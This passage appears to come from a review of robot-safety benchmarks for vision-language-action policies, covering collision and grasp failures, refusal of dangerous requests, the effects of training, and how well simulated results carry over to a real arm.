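Stopping is one of the easiest safe responses for a robot. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concentrate on tasks in which the robot has to keep moving safely. Their benchmark has 75 simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. In the 60 tasks that involve movement, any violation ends the run and counts as a failure, so unsafe successes don't raise a policy's score. They trained eight VLA models on nearly 20,000 collision-free demonstrations, none of them from the hardest level.

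One group of tasks tests whether the robot grasps each object by a safe part. The policy π0.5 succeeded in 79% of runs with objects in standard positions, but in only 35% when they were turned to unfamiliar angles. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 50% to 1%. The policies seem to have learned where to hold an object in a familiar pose, but not enough about its shape to find the same place when the object is turned.

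In another group, the robot has to move around a human hand holding something. At the hardest level, π0.5 succeeded in 51% of runs, collided in 10%, and failed without hitting anything in the other 39%. Cui and colleagues found that policies often stopped, moved back and forth until time ran out, got the arm into a position from which it couldn't continue, or picked up the wrong object. A conventional motion planner that received the exact positions of everything completed 87% of these tasks with no collisions, so the arm was physically capable of most of them. The policy had trouble finding a safe path from camera images and following it.

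Training π0.5 on ten times as many demonstrations of the same kind per task reduced its collision rate only from 12.7% to 10.0% and raised its success rate by only about two percentage points.

The other 15 tasks test whether a VLM would refuse a dangerous request. One of the two models tested refused 80% of openly malicious requests but 20% of requests with a subtle trap. The tasks include only dangerous requests, so the scores don't measure how often the models refuse safe ones.

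### Testing the three causes

The IS-Bench results are the clearest sign that missing knowledge can cause harm. With a list of the safety conditions, GPT-4o completed twice as many tasks safely, without further training or any change to its skills. The evidence is harder to interpret for policies that control the arm directly, because SafeStage's warnings may have disrupted their behavior as well as providing useful information.

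HazardArena strongly supports the idea that training failed to make the policies' actions depend on their consequences. Nothing in the safe examples trained π0 to treat a knife differently from a toy, and refusal examples changed its behaviour without making it less capable. But the refusal examples also taught π0 which instructions were dangerous, so they could also have supplied missing knowledge. Chen and colleagues argue that the models underlying these policies already contain some of this knowledge, and that training on actions fails to put it to use. Their evidence is that their VLM judge recognised most of the hazards, but the judge was a separate model, so this doesn't show what knowledge π0 contained. A better test would be to query the model inside π0 about the same scenes before and after refusal training.

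Some failures remain even when training includes only safe behaviour. In one group of ManiGuard tasks, the robot has to put an object into a drawer without knocking anything over. After training on safe demonstrations, every policy succeeded safely in less than 2% of runs. π0.5's safe success rate stayed close to zero even when the number of demonstrations rose from 8 to 40 per task. This suggests that the policies couldn't produce the necessary motion. Missing knowledge could also explain the failures. Peng and colleagues suggest that safe demonstrations contain few near-failures or recoveries, so a policy trained on them may never learn which small errors lead to a fall.

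The main obstacle to avoiding harm seems to depend on what the safe response requires. To refuse a dangerous request, a robot only has to recognise it and stop, and refusal examples taught this very effectively. A planner with reliable skills mostly needs to notice the hazard in time. When the robot has to find a different path or handle objects more precisely, knowing about the danger is often not enough.

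### From simulated violations to real ones

Most of these results come from simulators. Peng and colleagues checked how well their simulated results carried over to a real arm by running three trained policies on similar tasks in both settings. Each of the 12 comparisons used 30 simulated runs and 30 real ones. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success and 0.88 for safe success, but only 0.09 for violations. The simulated results were therefore a good guide to which policy would complete more tasks safely on the real arm, but a very poor guide to how often each would break a rule.

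Some of this mismatch may be noise. If the true violation rate is 20%, the rate measured over 30 runs will typically be off by about seven percentage points. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately, and a person judged the real runs while software judged the simulated ones. But the same kinds of accident occurred in both. For example, one policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer, both in simulation and on the real arm.

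Simulated tests are therefore better for finding out how a policy fails than for predicting how often it will. A company has to test real robots to learn how often they will spill coffee on its customers' laptops, and it can start with cups of water and laptops that are already broken.
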